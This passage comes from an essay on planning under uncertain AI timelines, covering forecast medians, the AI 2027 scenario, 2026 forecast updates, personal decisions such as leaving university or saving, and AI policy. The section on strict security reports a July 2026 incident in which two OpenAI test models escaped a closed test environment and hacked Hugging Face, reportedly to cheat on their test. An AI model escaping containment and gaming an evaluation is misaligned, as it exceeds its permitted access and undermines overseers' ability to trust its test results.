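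Ord made a similar mistake about his own work. After he published *The Precipice*, a book on the largest risks to humanity, he thought there was no longer time for another. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the proposal, the writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for people to read it. He later realized that he gave transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the risk of being late reduced the book's expected value by only a fifth. Given that risk, and because AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

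Planning for a single date also neglects the early part of the range. Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance that AI would arrive before January 2029, but someone who plans only for 2030 would see no value in an emergency plan that is useful only if AI arrives before then.

### The median as a deadline

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, described a related habit in 2025. She had seen people give up projects that had a chance of working but might not reach their peak until 2029, and then spend months looking for something faster. She said the replacements were usually worse and probably did less good even over the same period. These people seemed to think their work wouldn't count unless it was complete by the median date.

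Replacing a range of dates with a single date involves two errors. The first is to ignore the good a project does before it is finished. Suppose a project will yield 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and 4 in its fourth, and the median date for AI's arrival is three years away. The project will have yielded 6 units by then. If its founder instead abandons it at the start, searches for six months and finds something that yields a steady 2 units a year, she will have 5 units by the median date. Switching therefore loses 1 unit even if AI arrives on that date.

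The second error is forgetting that half of the probability lies after the median. If AI hasn't come by the end of the third year, the old project would yield 4 units in the fourth year, while the new one would yield 2.

Elmore was reporting what she had noticed, and nobody seems to have counted how many people do this. Some work is all or nothing, such as a safety law, which can't prevent a disaster if parliament passes it a month afterward. Even then, all a campaigner can learn from the median is that she has about an even chance of being too late if she finishes in that year.

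Elmore concluded that people should talk much less about timelines and choose work that is worth doing whenever advanced AI arrives. One person who replied agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought that narrower forecasts would still be very useful and that forecasting had already led governments to take advanced AI seriously.

### What a passed date shows

The opposite mistake is to treat a forecast date passing without AI as proof that the forecaster was wrong. Kokotajlo gave a 72% chance that the AI he was forecasting would not arrive before January 2029. If it doesn't, and he has learned nothing else, he should divide his remaining probabilities by 0.72. The probability that it arrives in the next presidential term then rises from 35% to 49%, in the term after that from 13% to 18%, and later still from 24% to 33%. His median moves from 2030 to early 2033. Without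 having changed his mind about anything, he would say in early 2029 that AI was about four years away, just as he would have said in early 2026.

To an outsider, repeatedly pushing back the predicted date of AGI looks like a prophet postponing the end of the world. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint. Its author expected people to say in 2028 that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but that AGI was still just around the corner. He compared this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. He suspected that some of the dread about AI came from people projecting emotional distress onto a real problem. So he proposed that if 2028 felt "basically like it does today", the community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom.

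The leading reply objected to 2028 as the date for a test. Its writer said that most of the people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought the most likely period was about 2032 to 2037. He considered *AI 2027* aggressive by comparison, and said a test in 2028 would make no sense for roughly 80% of the predictions people had registered. But he accepted that public attention was biased towards very short timelines, and expected many people to think the field had confidently predicted them.

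The author answered that his main question was about distress, and asked what anyone could observe by 2028 that would distinguish justified alarm from unjustified alarm. He also worried that people would find a new excuse if the test had to wait a decade. That worry is reasonable, because a forecast is worthless if no observation can count against it. Another commenter suggested reassessing in 2032 or 2034 instead, because he expected the growth of computing power to slow around 2030. He still thought people should expect to make large revisions over the next five years. Someone else pointed out that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence that AI will arrive later, but only weak evidence about how dangerous it will be.

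A year that passes without a predicted event counts against a forecast to the extent that the forecaster expected the event by then. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". "Almost certainly" can be read as 95%. If 2030 ends without such AI, the odds in favour of his forecast over one that gave it a 50% chance by that date should fall by a factor of ten. The same outcome would barely count against a forecaster who had given it 10%.

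### AI 2027

The best-known case of readers turning a range into a date is how they read *AI 2027*, a detailed story that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published in April 2025. In the story, AI nearly automates all coding early in 2027 and then improves itself, within about a year, until it far exceeds the best humans at every mental task. AI kills almost everyone in 2030 in one ending, while in the other the leading company slows down long enough to get its AI under control.

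Lifland explained the choice of year on the AXRP podcast, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. When the team began writing in 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except staying on course through long tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark that AI seemed unlikely to master by then.

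By the time *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would be annoying. The other authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s, with Lifland's around 2031. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about one future in five would go faster.

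The scenario's title named a year, and its authors noted their longer medians in a footnote on the front page. According to Ord, many news outlets reported the story as a sharp prediction. A critic wrote in *my ai predictions for 2027* that he had pictured himself at Christmas 2027, "sipping eggnog and gloating about how right I was". One of the scenario's authors replied that if the claim was just that AI would take longer than 2027, they all agreed with it, and asked for the critic's own median.

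Others accused the team of choosing an early year to frighten people. When asked in mid-2025, Kokotajlo said he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, and that he now gave it 50% by the end of 2028. Some readers still thought that naming the mode, the single most likely year, was a little disingenuous, and that 2029 or 2030 would have been fairer and kept the story relevant for longer. One author was comfortable with any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles, as long as the team was open about the choice. A sympathetic reader compared the scenario to a work plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months but write out steps that add up to four, leaving two months for delays she can't specify in advance.

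Lifland argues that a concrete scenario gives people something definite to disagree with, helps those who accept it to set priorities, and holds readers who would give up on an abstract argument. He admits that each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, but he also thinks that a story can be too cautious if the writer picks the most likely event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but there is a 52% chance that it happens at least once in two years. A story that included only the most likely event each month would leave it out. The team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

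The detail has also made the scenario easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers with what had happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Nobody could have graded a range of "2027 to after 2050" this way after a year. There was a good case for writing the scenario, and the authors were open about their medians, but they could have foreseen how people would read the title.

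### One year, several events

Two people who name the same year may have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some of the events that people's timelines refer to: the arrival of an AI system with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be months or many years apart.

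The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones of its own. Besides the automated coder, these include a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. A later milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord used is for this later milestone.

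People also use a date forecast for one event as evidence about another. One participant in the "chilling out" discussion had noticed AI safety people citing a forecast of January 2027 from the forecasting site Metaculus to show that experts expect human-level AI within a few years. That forecast was for "weakly general AI", which is easier to achieve.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The two are often given the same date. After reading new evidence in November 2026, he became much more confident in the first claim but only moderately more confident in the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still hold progress back. Someone who used his date for the first event as a date for the second would leave out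 his main uncertainty.

More precise definitions help, but they have drawbacks. When a commenter objected that Ord's threshold was vague, Ord replied that he wanted to know when people's work has to be done by. If he used a measurable milestone such as "99% of remote jobs", he would still have to forecast how that milestone relates to the real deadline. His answer would also depend on how hard the last 1% of those jobs are, which hardly matters.

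### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts changed considerably during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that in April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the group's estimates shortened only slightly.

Then the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI at about twice the earlier rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It warned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

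Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Even the lowest is above the 27% that Kokotajlo gave the same milestone in the forecast Ord used, although his deadline of 2028 was a year later. In August, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November, even for the group's most aggressive member. They wrote the update quickly and say it may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

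| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, in AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
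| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

METR's other November report measures what public models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's original chart, time horizons doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations,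 and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Time horizons have also become harder to measure. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test.

Even a perfectly regular trend would give a range of dates, because nobody knows how long a time horizon AI needs to automate coding. Suppose the best time horizon is 24 hours at the end of 2026 and doubles every four months. If the threshold is one working year, or about 2,000 hours, AI reaches it after just over six doublings, in early 2029. If the threshold is three working years, the date moves to the summer of 2029. Kokotajlo changed his own threshold from three years to one in April. He requires success on 80% of tasks, which is harder and would make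 both dates later. The dates come sooner if progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and they could come much later if judgement turns out to be the bottleneck.

Errors in the human completion times behind the chart seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but if horizons double every four months, that is only about five months of progress. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Extrapolating the trend in a straight line to tasks of a year or more means assuming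 that no such change lies ahead.

Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting to the news by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, but also if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

The November forecast doesn't automatically favour quick projects either. Suppose the two projects from the earlier example start at the end of 2026. Someone who gives AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 should cut the value of the one-year project from 4 units to 1.4, because AI will probably arrive before it can pay off. The five-year project is still worth more if AI, given that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, has more than a 40% chance of taking at least four more years. Choosing between the projects therefore requires an estimate of that chance,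 which can't be worked out from the median.

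## Personal and project costs if AI comes later

A planner who considers the whole range of dates still has to work out what each action would do at each of them, and it is easy to skip the later ones. People naturally describe dropping a long project, leaving university or giving up saving by what they would gain if AI arrives soon. Almost any decision looks good when judged this way, because this leaves out what they would lose if AI arrives late.

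### The missing term

Take an action that gains g units of good in the short world and costs c units in the long one, both compared with what the planner would otherwise have done. If p is her credence in the short world, the action is worth taking when

p × g > (1 − p) × c

At a credence of 25%, g has to be more than three times c. An action that gains 2 in the short world and costs 1 in the long one has an expected value of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, so she should turn it down. If she forgets c, she will score it at +0.5 however large c is. At a credence of 10%, g has to exceed nine times c, while at 60% it only has to exceed two thirds of c.

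Because g and c measure the good done, g already includes any extra leverage in the short world. The planner can instead use fit scores and put the leverage into the weights, which makes them 50/50 in the running example. The action then passes if it gains more fit in the short world than it loses in the long one. Swapping the slow project for the quick one gains 0.7 and loses 0.6, so it passes. Measured in good done, the gain triples to 2.1 and the loss stays at 0.6, a ratio of 3.5, which also passes.

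She shouldn't mix the two methods, because that would count leverage twice. A swap that gained 0.4 and lost 0.6 fails under either method. But it would seem to pass easily if she tripled the gain to 1.2 to account for leverage and also weighted the worlds equally, since the equal weights already include leverage.

### Private costs at plain credence

Leverage weights apply only to effects on how AI turns out, and a smaller pension has no such effect. Suppose a decision will leave the planner $40,000 poorer if AI comes late, which has a 75% probability, and no worse off if it comes soon, because by then she will have either died or become rich enough not to need the money. Her expected loss is 0.75 × $40,000, or $30,000. If she uses her 50/50 planning weights, she will put it at only $20,000. Her work may well matter three times as much if AI comes soon, but that doesn't change the probability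 that AI comes late and she needs the money.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, described in *Personal AI Planning* (2024) how he planned differently for work and home. He thought AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He planned for that at work, because better AI makes pathogens easier to design and a detection system more urgent. At home he kept saving for retirement, booking dance gigs a year or more ahead, and raising his children for what he called "the world of the recent past". He reasoned that most scenarios with extremely capable AI look either very good or very bad, and that how he had saved or spent wouldn't matter much in either case. His private choices would matter most if AI turned out to be about as big a deal as the internet.

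This is the argument from leverage in reverse. Kaufman doesn't treat it as absolute. He suspects that buying solar panels was a mistake because it tied up money, and he is a bit more willing to put up with sore wrists than to have treatment that hurts now and helps years later.

Some costs are only partly private. Savings can pay for a year of unpaid safety research, and a degree can lead to a government job with some say over AI. Because those effects can affect how AI turns out, the leverage weights apply to them, while plain credence applies to the rest of the cost. Mowshowitz had the public part in mind in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* when he told readers to stay "sane and healthy and financially intact" in case they later got a chance to help.

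Mowshowitz also argues that the private g tends to be small. He sees few good ways to trade away a lot in the normal case for much more enjoyment in the unusual one. He thinks living as though there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month, but even people who expect disaster within the decade have enough time left to tire of it and face the consequences.

### Leaving university

Reports in 2025 that fear of AI was driving students out of Harvard and MIT trace back to a Forbes article. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* reports that Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, told Forbes she had worried she might not live to graduate. Its Harvard source is Nikola Jurković, an alumnus who sympathised with leaving. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) had already described a Stanford computer science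 student who left because AI was developing so fast. His officemate, Clymer, had apparently done the same.

That makes two people for certain and probably three, all of whom joined the same nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. The shared employer may only reflect where reporters look for such people. There is no sign of a wider exodus. Wise (2026) notes in *Is College Dropout TikTok Telling the Truth About Gen Z?* that videos of first-year students quitting have gone viral, while the data show that Gen Z drops out no more than earlier generations did. However, a few dozen departures from two universities would be far too few to show up in national figures.

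Blair was acting on her own forecast, not just planning as if timelines were short. She told Forbes that she expected human extinction in "a large majority of the scenarios". Changing the mind of a student who believes that requires arguing about the forecast. But a student who gives short timelines a 25% chance, and leaves school because she has resolved to plan for them, may have overlooked how leaving would affect her if AI comes later.

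Jurković's case for leaving college is that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, every year at college is a year taken from a short career. That is a fair description of g. To see how c enters, suppose a student has two years left and could earn $120,000 in that time by leaving. Not having the degree will cost her $200,000 over the rest of her career if AI comes late, and nothing if it comes soon. At her plain credence of 75% that AI comes late, her expected loss is $150,000, so on money alone she should stay. With 50/50 weights, she would put the loss at $100,000 and leave.

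She may still have a good reason to go. If the job is in AI safety, the full leverage applies to the good she does there, and she might think that good worth an expected private loss of $30,000. She can use a formula to avoid underestimating the loss, but not to decide how much of her own money to give up for a given amount of good.

Taking a leave of absence instead of withdrawing changes the calculation, because she can go back if AI is slow to arrive. If returning late would cost her $40,000 rather than $200,000, leaving is the better financial choice as long as there is more than a one in four chance that she would return and finish. The result therefore depends heavily on how often people return. Nobody seems to have counted this among those who left because of AI, though Blair had no plans to go back. The university's rules determine only whether she is allowed to return, not how likely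 she is to do so.

AI could also change the degree's value if timelines are long. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace in 2023 that computer science students were looking at what ChatGPT could already do with code and drawing their own conclusions. But if AI lets every applicant submit a decent work sample, employers may rely more on degrees to tell applicants apart. Either effect would change the $200,000 figure, but neither justifies using 50/50 weights.

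### Saving for retirement

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic that he does not pay into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around (Wong 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). The title of a forum post, *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, describes a whole workplace doing the same. Elon Musk made the opposite forecast but also dismissed saving for retirement, saying on a podcast in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" because AI and robots would give everyone whatever they wanted (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*).

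Soares and Musk are both acting on what they believe, and the replies to them are about their forecasts. In *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, the economics columnist Schrager (2026) calls herself an AI optimist but still thinks people need to save, because AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics.

People who are unsure whether Musk is right risk more by not saving than by saving. If he is wrong, those who didn't save will be poor in old age, whereas if he is right, those who saved will only have gone without a few things before a time of plenty. Musk himself loses nothing either way, but only 55% of American adults had three months' expenses set aside in a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

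The relevant probability is the chance that AI makes the planner's savings irrelevant before she needs them, not the 25% she gives the short world. If she is thirty, that period covers several decades, so the chance may be much higher than 25%. But AI could also arrive without making her savings irrelevant. If she lost her job to AI and still had to pay rent, she would need them even more.

One rule of thumb is to estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have come by the time you retire, and to save that percentage of your usual amount. Under Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, a person retiring that year would save half as much as usual. The rule's inventor offered it as a rough draft, and his first calculations suggested saving somewhat more.

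A simple model shows why. Let s be the share of income a person saves, q the chance that the savings will matter, and γ a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. If she would save 20% when q is 1, her best choice in general satisfies

s / (1 − s) = 0.25 × q^(1/γ)

For q = 0.5, the rule of thumb gives 10%. The model gives 11% if γ is 1, and 17% if γ is 3, which describes someone who minds poverty much more than she enjoys luxury. A 50% chance that the money will be useless gives her reason to save only slightly less.

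AI may not be a reason to save less. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* says that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar now than after 2050. A commenter replied that $1,000 invested in the market might grow to a million by 2040, when there could be much better things to buy, though he was unsure that capital would still be worth anything.

Some people who do save avoid retirement accounts to keep their money within reach. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Kaufman argues that this is often a bad decision, at least in the United States, because the accounts are less restrictive than they look. Savers can move a Roth 401(k), a workplace account funded with after-tax income, into a similar personal account and withdraw their contributions without tax or penalty. Bankruptcy law also protects roughly the first $1.5 million. Mowshowitz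 says that emptying an account in an emergency takes about a week and costs 10% of the money plus any tax due.

Suppose the planner puts $10,000 into such an account and would need it back early in the short world, at a penalty of $1,000. Her expected loss is $250. By the break-even condition, the account is still the better choice if its advantages in the long world are worth more than $333. A modest contribution from her employer would be enough.

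Critics sometimes judge people's sincerity about AI by whether they are saving for retirement. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who asked a man with dire views on AI whether he was saving for retirement and for his children's education. The man avoided the question, and Bloom suspected that his views had no effect on how he lived. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have pressed similar challenges. The test might expose someone who claims to be certain, but it doesn't work on someone who plans for short timelines while thinking there is a 75% chance that AI comes later. She ought to be saving, and she can spend her whole working week on the other 25% without contradiction. Mowshowitz makes the same point about borrowing, arguing that you need far less certainty to justify devoting your time to AI risk than to justify betting your finances on it.

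He also recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Given how close the world came to nuclear war, he is not sure they were so crazy. But even if they were right about the odds, those who reached 65 had to live without the retirement savings.

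### Projects that take five years or more

If AI comes later, the loss is usually a better project that somebody gave up for a quicker one. Ord's essay for Forethought lists work that has large benefits, but only after some years: founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, writing a book, foundational research, a PhD, a major change of career, rising through a large organisation or government, and training promising students. Most of these achieve less than quicker options over three years, but many achieve more later.

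In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it has more than 10,000 members. If it had grown at a steady rate from two members, it would have doubled about every 17 months and had only nine members after three years. Anyone judging it at that point would probably have told the founders to do something else. Ord's other example is AI governance. He had never heard of the field ten years ago, when he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found it. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them.

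Ord's examples are successes, but most new movements stay small, and a fair estimate has to include those too. The further book he thought he had no time for is a better example for the calculation, because its value doesn't depend on spectacular growth. The book keeps 80% of its value after allowing for the risk of being late, so it beats a quick alternative that is sure to be in time if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good. If effort counts three times as much in the short world, the short and long worlds get weights of 43% and 57%, and the book has to do more than 1.75 times as much good. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and if that is true of the book, it is still the better choice.

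Toby Ord had the same doubt before he wrote *The Precipice*, when he thought AGI might already be too close. There was enough time, and he keeps meeting people who work on the largest risks because they read the book. One lucky outcome doesn't prove that the gamble was good, but it would be a good gamble at the odds he gives now.

### Working at an emergency pace

People who expect AI soon may work at a pace they can't sustain. Suppose a researcher works at 1.3 times her normal pace for three years, wears herself out, and manages only half her normal pace for the next three. If AI arrives at the end of the third year, she has gained 0.9 years of work. If it arrives at the end of the sixth, she has lost 0.6 years of work. Both are effects on AI, so she may use the 50/50 weights, and the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. That reverses if she needs more than about three and a half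 years at half pace to recover. Her own misery counts separately and in full, because she suffers it whether AI comes early or late.

Everything therefore depends on how likely she is to burn out and for how long. Mowshowitz is sure that burning out doesn't help anyone and that people who keep up a normal life are more effective, especially over time, but this is his judgement. In a forum discussion, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person described seeking counselling after their timelines shortened by about twenty years in a few months, which felt like a terminal diagnosis. They kept saving for retirement but spent more freely. Their distress came from what they believed rather than from overwork, and the researcher can't estimate a burnout rate from a single account. She would learn more from how she coped with her last long stretch of overwork.

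### Work that stays useful

The best reply to these concerns is that c is often small. Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to long ones in most areas, and to do little damage there. For example, a method for catching AI systems that deceive their developers is still useful if transformative AI takes fifteen years instead of three. Greenblatt thinks work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones.

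In the running example, the quick project needs a fit of only 0.2 in the long world to match the slow one.

Work done for short timelines may not stay useful if AI comes later. It loses its value when it depends on details that won't last. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years ago, and in another nine years, security procedures written for one company's current systems could be nearly worthless. Quick work can also use up something that is hard to replace, such as a donor's patience or the public's trust, and this problem is most serious in policy. Even work that stays useful can have personal costs. A researcher who skipped pension contributions to do the work is still missing them in 2040, even if the research is still useful.

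Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should go into making a good future better, as well as preventing a catastrophe, and that work on making a good future better has more leverage when AI comes late. If both premises are true, the gap in the world where AI comes late is larger than he supposes, but he doesn't currently accept either.

### Switching later

The other reply is that the planner can change course. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, argues that switching from short timelines to long ones is easier than the reverse, because if AI comes slowly there will be time to make a new plan. Someone halfway through a six-year training programme when AI arrives won't have that time. This is one of several reasons he tentatively favours planning for the date by which he thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

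Delaney himself makes an exception for work that has to happen in sequence and can't be rushed at the end, such as building a community or negotiating certain international agreements. On Ord's forecast, a five-year project that starts now has an 80% chance of finishing before transformative AI. If the planner first spends three years on short-timeline work, the chance drops to about 67% (assuming the probability that transformative AI has arrived rises in a straight line from 20% at five years to 50% at twelve). Delay does more harm to work that compounds. A movement that grew at the steady rate in the Giving What We Can example, but started three years later, would be less than a quarter as large at any given date.

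Adding people can make up for a late start only where they can work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining the work. Teams of AI agents, such as Anthropic's, are improving those means, so some research that used to take ten years in sequence may soon take much less. They seem less likely to shorten the time it takes two officials to become friends, or a graduate to become someone a minister listens to.

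People who stop saving can switch back later, but catching up costs money. A woman who skips saving $5,000 a year at ages 25, 26 and 27 will have about $100,000 less at 65, if investments return 5% a year above inflation. To make up the difference at 35, she would need to pay in about $23,000, rather than the $15,000 she skipped.

A planner who intends to switch to slower work once AI stops looking close may never see a reason to switch if she relies on a forecast like Kokotajlo's, whose median moves later as uneventful years pass. She could make the same short plan in 2026 and again in 2029, each time putting off the project that needed ten years.

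## Policies and public warnings if AI comes later

Someone who stops saving because she expects AI soon mostly risks her own money. If she calls for laws or public warnings and AI comes late, much of the harm falls on other people, and she can't undo the laws or warnings on her own.

In March 2025, in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark divided AI policies by how they would look if powerful AI came later. He called actions "no regret" if they help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040. His examples were building up independent organisations that test AI, helping governments monitor AI's effects on the economy, investing in chip factories and electricity, and improving security at the leading AI companies. Clark had previously advocated only such policies. But he was increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and he thought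 these policies would almost certainly not be enough if it did.

Stronger measures would help more if timelines are short, but people might regret them if timelines are long. Clark's first example was security strict enough to make hacking and insider threats much less likely, but also extremely unpleasant for staff. It would slow technological progress, and companies might later abandon it as too onerous. He also considered forcing companies to let outsiders test each model before release. That would add friction, and he feared a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. His last example was dramatising a particular misuse of AI to get politicians' attention. If the misuse never happened, the people who warned of it would look alarmist, and the public would take later warnings less seriously. On any timeline, the campaign might also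 give somebody the idea of misusing AI that way.

Clark thought these questions had no obvious answers. A policy can have large downsides if timelines are long and still meet the break-even condition, so calling it regretful doesn't settle whether to adopt it. The two categories also overlap, since both include security, in different amounts. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would bear the costs of strict security and compulsory testing, so he knew more about those costs than most people and had more reason to dwell on them.

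### Strict security

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, it sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The law also doesn't require security of the kind Clark described.

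The best evidence of the expense and delay caused by strict security comes from OpenAI's response to an accident in July 2026. Two models it was testing escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI then tightened its security. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that OpenAI paused one kind of training on its next models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold.

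So the delay Clark feared is real, although OpenAI did not estimate its length and was worried about models getting out, while Clark was mainly worried about hackers breaking in. The length of the delay depends on when AI would otherwise have arrived. If strict security slows progress by 10%, AI that would have come in three years arrives about four months late, and AI that would have come in fifteen arrives about twenty months late. Clark sees slower progress as a drawback, but someone who wants more time to prepare for AI would see at least some of those months as a benefit.

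The backlash Clark described hasn't appeared at OpenAI. The company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards throughout. Its motives may be mixed. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies, because newer ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. He also thought the rules might be necessary.

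Clark also predicted that companies would relax their security after a while, and a few months is too short to test that. A company whose rivals never tightened their security will be more tempted to relax its own. A Google DeepMind employee made a similar point about slowing down, saying that only the leaders were in a position to do it and asking whether Elon Musk's xAI ever would voluntarily.

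### Compulsory testing and audits

SB 1047 would have required safety tests for some models before release. After it was vetoed, legislators in several states wrote bills that focused on transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Some legislators still tried to require outside evaluation. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act also included one at first, but it was removed after fierce opposition. CSIS reports that under the final versions of both laws, companies have to disclose only whether they used an outside evaluator.

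The backlash Clark expected therefore did appear, but while legislators were still drafting the California and New York laws. Legislators removed compulsory testing during drafting, so the laws are poor evidence of what its downsides would be.

Illinois kept a version of it in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law requires the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that it passed with broad support. Anthropic backed the bill and sent representatives to the signing, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Carson, 2026). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. An annual audit of a company's practices is milder than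 a test that each model must pass before release. The law is only a few months old, so it is too early to know what the audits will cost or find.

There is little evidence from the other two states yet either. California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised summaries of safety incidents in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Trade groups such as CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, had warned that the California and New York bills would stifle innovation. Both laws now exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their main requirements, which should limit the harm to small firms. Transparency laws also seem to provoke less hostility than SB 1047 did. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency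 "the right starting point" for a technology that changes this fast.

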